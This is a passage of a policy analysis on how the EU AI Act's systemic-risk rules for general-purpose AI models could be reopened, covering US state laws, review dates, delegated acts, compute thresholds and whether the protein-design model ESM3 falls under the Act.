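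The resemblance between the laws does not prove that the states copied the EU, because all three regimes rely on the safety framework, which the companies had invented before any of them. The best document on the connection is a letter that OpenAI sent to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, in August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53. OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was thus using the EU code as a benchmark in its home state within weeks of the code's publication, though mainly to avoid a second set of duties. California did not accept signing the code as a substitute.

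The state laws strengthen the EU's position in one respect, because a developer that has to maintain a safety framework for California gains little by abandoning it in Europe. They also make published frameworks enforceable, since California can fine a company that breaks the one it published. But the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to keep their public frameworks vague and put the detail the EU requires in the confidential version.

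The state laws also make the EU's influence harder to identify. Most of the leading developers are based in California, and Anthropic presented its December 2025 compliance framework as a response to California's SB 53. If developers continue to publish such documents, California will deserve much of the credit. The EU's contribution should be easier to see in the duties that the states did not adopt, such as outside evaluation and a minimum level of security.

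This division could change if the US federal government overrides the state laws. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but overriding these laws would generally take an act of Congress. If Congress did so without setting similar duties, the European rules would be the main legal reason for American developers to keep their safety frameworks.

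## How the model rules could be reopened

The Digital Omnibus left the model rules almost unchanged, but the AI Act requires the Commission to review the whole law by 2029. Only Parliament and the Council can change the systemic-risk duties themselves. Without a new law, the Commission can change which models fall under those duties and much of what providers must do to meet them.

### Changes that need Parliament and the Council

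Article 112 sets the dates of the official reviews. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Digital Omnibus did not amend this article. By 2 August 2028 the Commission must report on the Act's system of supervision, on standards for energy-efficient general-purpose AI models, and on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. None of these reports has to cover the systemic-risk duties, although the one on the AI Office could lead to stronger enforcement of them. The general evaluation of the Act is due by 2 August 2029. It must consider whether the EU needs a separate enforcement agency, and the Commission can attach a proposal to amend the Act.

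The 2029 date is awkward because European elections take place that June. An outgoing Commission would send its evaluation to a newly elected Parliament and leave the next Commission to deal with the consequences. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which was fast. At that speed, the Commission would have to propose a new law by late summer 2028 for the present Parliament to pass it before breaking up for the elections.

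The Commission can propose amendments without waiting for these reviews. Article 112(10) requires it to do so whenever necessary, particularly in response to new technology. It proposed the Digital Omnibus more than three years before the general evaluation was due.

The Digital Fitness Check could lead to another early proposal. The Commission opened this review in November 2025, together with the omnibus, to examine whether the EU's digital laws work, what they cost and whether they overlap. It took comments until March 2026 and has said that amendments could follow in the second half of its term, which begins in mid-2027.

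Companies could argue for cutting the model rules because they overlap with other laws. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), so OpenAI has to assess systemic risks under both the DSA and the AI Act. It could ask for one assessment to replace the other. Lena-Maria Böswald, of the think tank interface, rejects this in an analysis that Uuk summarises, because the DSA does not regulate how companies build or train models. She would prefer that the Commission's DSA team and the AI Office connect their risk assessments.

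### Changes the Commission can make itself

The Act gives the Commission the power to update some technical parts of the law through measures called delegated acts. Article 51(3) lets it change the compute threshold for systemic risk and add benchmarks, and Article 52(4) lets it update the Annex XIII criteria for designating models. Parliament and the Council cannot amend a delegated act, but either can block it within three months, or six if one of them extends the period. Blocking one in Parliament takes a majority of all members, 361 of 720.

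These powers run for five years from 1 August 2024, according to the final text of the Digital Omnibus published by the Council of the EU. They then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire. Either institution can also revoke them at any time.

The Commission may change the threshold only when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Act gives more efficient hardware as one example of a relevant development. This is a reason to raise the threshold, because large training runs become cheaper and more companies cross it. The Act's other example, better algorithms, is a reason to lower it, because models can reach the same capabilities with less compute. If the Commission raised the threshold only to help European companies compete, a court might find that it had exceeded its powers.

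The Commission's guidelines are easier to change because they are not binding and the other institutions cannot veto changes. They contain the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for classifying a model as general-purpose and the strict interpretation of "free and open-source".

The AI Office can also organise an update of the Code of Practice. The experts who wrote the safety chapter suggested reviewing it every two years, which would mean a first review in mid-2027. An update would commit only the companies that sign it. The Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, so the Commission can no longer extend the code to companies that haven't signed it, such as Meta. It can still write common rules for all providers, but only if the AI Office finds the code inadequate.

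The Commission can make its expectations more precise even without an update. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study published by DG CNECT, the Commission's technology department, interprets the commitment on who inside a company manages systemic risk. The code requires each company to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The study turns this requirement into a detailed checklist, drawing on practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist does not bind companies, but the AI Office could use it when questioning them.

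Harmonised standards could eventually replace the code. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the code only "until a harmonised standard is published". The European standards bodies would write the standard, as with the high-risk rules, and once the Commission recognised it, a company that followed it would be presumed to comply. If the standard were less demanding than the code, the duties would weaken in practice without a vote in Parliament.

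### The timetable

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | First review of the code, if the AI Office follows the drafters' suggestion |
| From mid-2027 | Possible proposals after the Digital Fitness Check |
| 2 August 2028 | Reports due on supervision, the AI Office and energy-efficiency standards |
| About 1 November 2028 | Commission's report due on its delegated powers |
| About 1 May 2029 | Last date for Parliament or the Council to stop those powers from renewing |
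| **June 2029** | **European elections** |
| 2 August 2029 | General evaluation of the Act due, with a proposal if appropriate |
| Late 2029 | Next Commission expected to take office |
| 2 August 2031 | Report due on enforcement of the Act |

Delegated acts, new guidelines and the recognition of standards have no fixed dates.

### Who wants looser rules

The technology lobby group CCIA considers the present compute threshold outdated and wants it raised. The experts who wrote the code's safety chapter also suggested raising it, so that the duties apply only to companies at the frontier.

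Mario Draghi's idea of basing enforcement on demonstrated risks would go further and would require a new law.

Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta, would benefit from lighter duties because they cannot use some of the code's safeguards. No government is known to have asked to exempt open models from the systemic-risk duties.

Article 53(2) frees open models from two documentation duties, unless they carry systemic risk. The simplest amendment would be to delete that exception. Developers of open models with systemic risk would then have less paperwork, but they would keep all their safety duties under Article 55 unless lawmakers amended that article itself.

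### What a threshold of 10^26 would do

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. By outside estimates, only two or three of these exceeded 10^26, probably including xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A threshold of 10^26 would therefore have removed about nine in ten of these models from the presumption of systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25, would have dropped out, and Mistral's largest models probably would have too.

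The share would probably be smaller now because developers have since trained larger models, but they publish too few figures for a reliable count. It is also unclear how many companies would have escaped the systemic-risk duties. A provider keeps those duties as long as one of its models is covered, and the 2025 estimates are too rough to show whether Google and Anthropic each had a model above 10^26.

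A model below the new threshold could still be covered, because the threshold only creates a presumption, but the burden of proof would change. Providers of models between 10^25 and 10^26 would no longer have to argue for an exception. They would first judge for themselves whether their models matched the most advanced ones, and the AI Office would need evidence to contradict them.

In return, the Office could focus its few specialists on the largest models. Developers would also face the same compute threshold in the EU, California and New York.

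### Who wants stricter rules

**Models used only in-house.** Only an amendment could clearly close the gap that Huijts sees in the Act's protection against risks from unreleased models.

That amendment would be hard to write. Under the definitions reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a company can "put into service" an AI system for its own use, but not a model. Even if lawmakers added models, the definition would cover only "own use in the Union", and most frontier developers work in the United States. Lawmakers might instead have to apply the duties to all the advanced models of any company that sells one in Europe. They would also have to narrow Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, because a developer might claim that exemption for a model it uses only to design the next one.

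In their November letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked for verification of what providers declare. The Commission could take a first step towards this on its own. Article 53(5) lets it prescribe methods for calculating a model's compute and energy use, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable".

The AI Office can inspect premises and question staff only when it supervises AI systems, so using these powers to supervise models would require a change in the law. Under the final text published by the Council of the EU, the Office can also charge providers of AI systems up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day they obstruct an investigation. Lawmakers could extend all these powers to the supervision of models, and the 2028 report on the AI Office would be an obvious occasion to propose the change.

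Uuk reports that some MEPs want to add rules on liability for damage caused by AI, to fill gaps in the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP, says the Commission has neglected the subject. After the summer's incidents, he also complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss does not speak for his group, but his criticism shows that demands for firmer action also come from von der Leyen's own party.

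### A biology model outside the definition

Specialised models can be dangerous without being general-purpose. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about ESM3, a model that designs proteins. ESM3 predicts the rest of a protein from part of its sequence or structure, or from keywords for its function. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through an interface with safety filters.

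The researchers divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that they did not test them experimentally. They also cite other researchers who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk.

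Their legal argument starts from the Act's requirement that a model be general-purpose before it can carry systemic risk in the legal sense. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality", which the Act does not define. Several passages support including ESM3. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, meaning without human labels. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, and Recital 110 lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks.

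The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model requires it to generate language, or images or video from text, because the Commission believes no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Its guidelines also exclude models built specifically to play chess or to simulate weather or physical systems. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 currently escapes meaningful regulation under the Act.

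This is a reasonable reading of the guidelines, but the paper contains a significant error about compute. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest ESM3 model and concludes that even this version is well above the 10^23 rule of thumb. The developer gives that figure for the largest model, and Biohub's *ESM3*, the release announcement, likewise pairs "over" 10^24 FLOP with 98 billion parameters. The smallest model has one-seventieth as many parameters. If it trained on the same amount of data, its compute would be:

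1.07 × 10^24 × (1.4 ÷ 98) ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The standard formula gives an even lower figure, about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through the training data, which EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* puts at 771 billion tokens. Both results are well below 10^23 FLOP.

The error matters for one of the paper's main remedies, in which Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission drop or widen the language requirement in its guidelines. That could bring the largest ESM3 model, which already has safety filters, under the rules, but the downloadable model that worries them most would still fall below the compute threshold. The Commission could include it anyway, since the test is only indicative. But according to the model card, the developer removed data on viruses and some proteins from dangerous organisms before training, which weakens the case for including it. Qureshi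 and colleagues do not take this into account.

The researchers also suggest that a model could count as general if it performs many tasks within one field, though a weather model that forecasts rain, wind and storms might then qualify. Another of their remedies avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. This is the most direct solution, but it requires amending Article 51.

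### Why a proposal to strengthen the rules could weaken them

If the Commission proposed to extend Article 51 or 55, Parliament and the Council could rewrite the proposal. In the Digital Omnibus, they added a ban the Commission had not proposed and gave machinery a lighter regime. A government that wanted the threshold raised to 10^26 could demand this in return for supporting duties on in-house models. The Commission can withdraw a proposal if amendments would defeat its purpose, but it would then also lose the stricter rules it had proposed.

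There was no known attempt to cut the systemic-risk duties in 2026, which suggests that the danger of their being weakened is limited. But a first fine would give developers and the American government more reason to seek cuts.

Many supporters of stricter rules therefore start with measures that do not reopen the Act. The safety groups' two letters of 2026 asked the Commission to make full use of its existing powers, and Uuk relies on updates to the code. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy for ESM3 and would combine it with new guidelines. They also suggest using other laws, such as export controls on goods with military uses or the proposed EU Biotech Act. Adding duties through a separate law would not open the AI Act to amendments.

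These measures would not solve the problem of in-house models, so supporters will have to accept that gap or risk an amendment. Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra is among those who want the Act updated as the technology develops. By late September 2026, the Commission had not decided whether to regulate more, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises. It was weighing the economic and geopolitical downsides of doing so if other countries did not follow.
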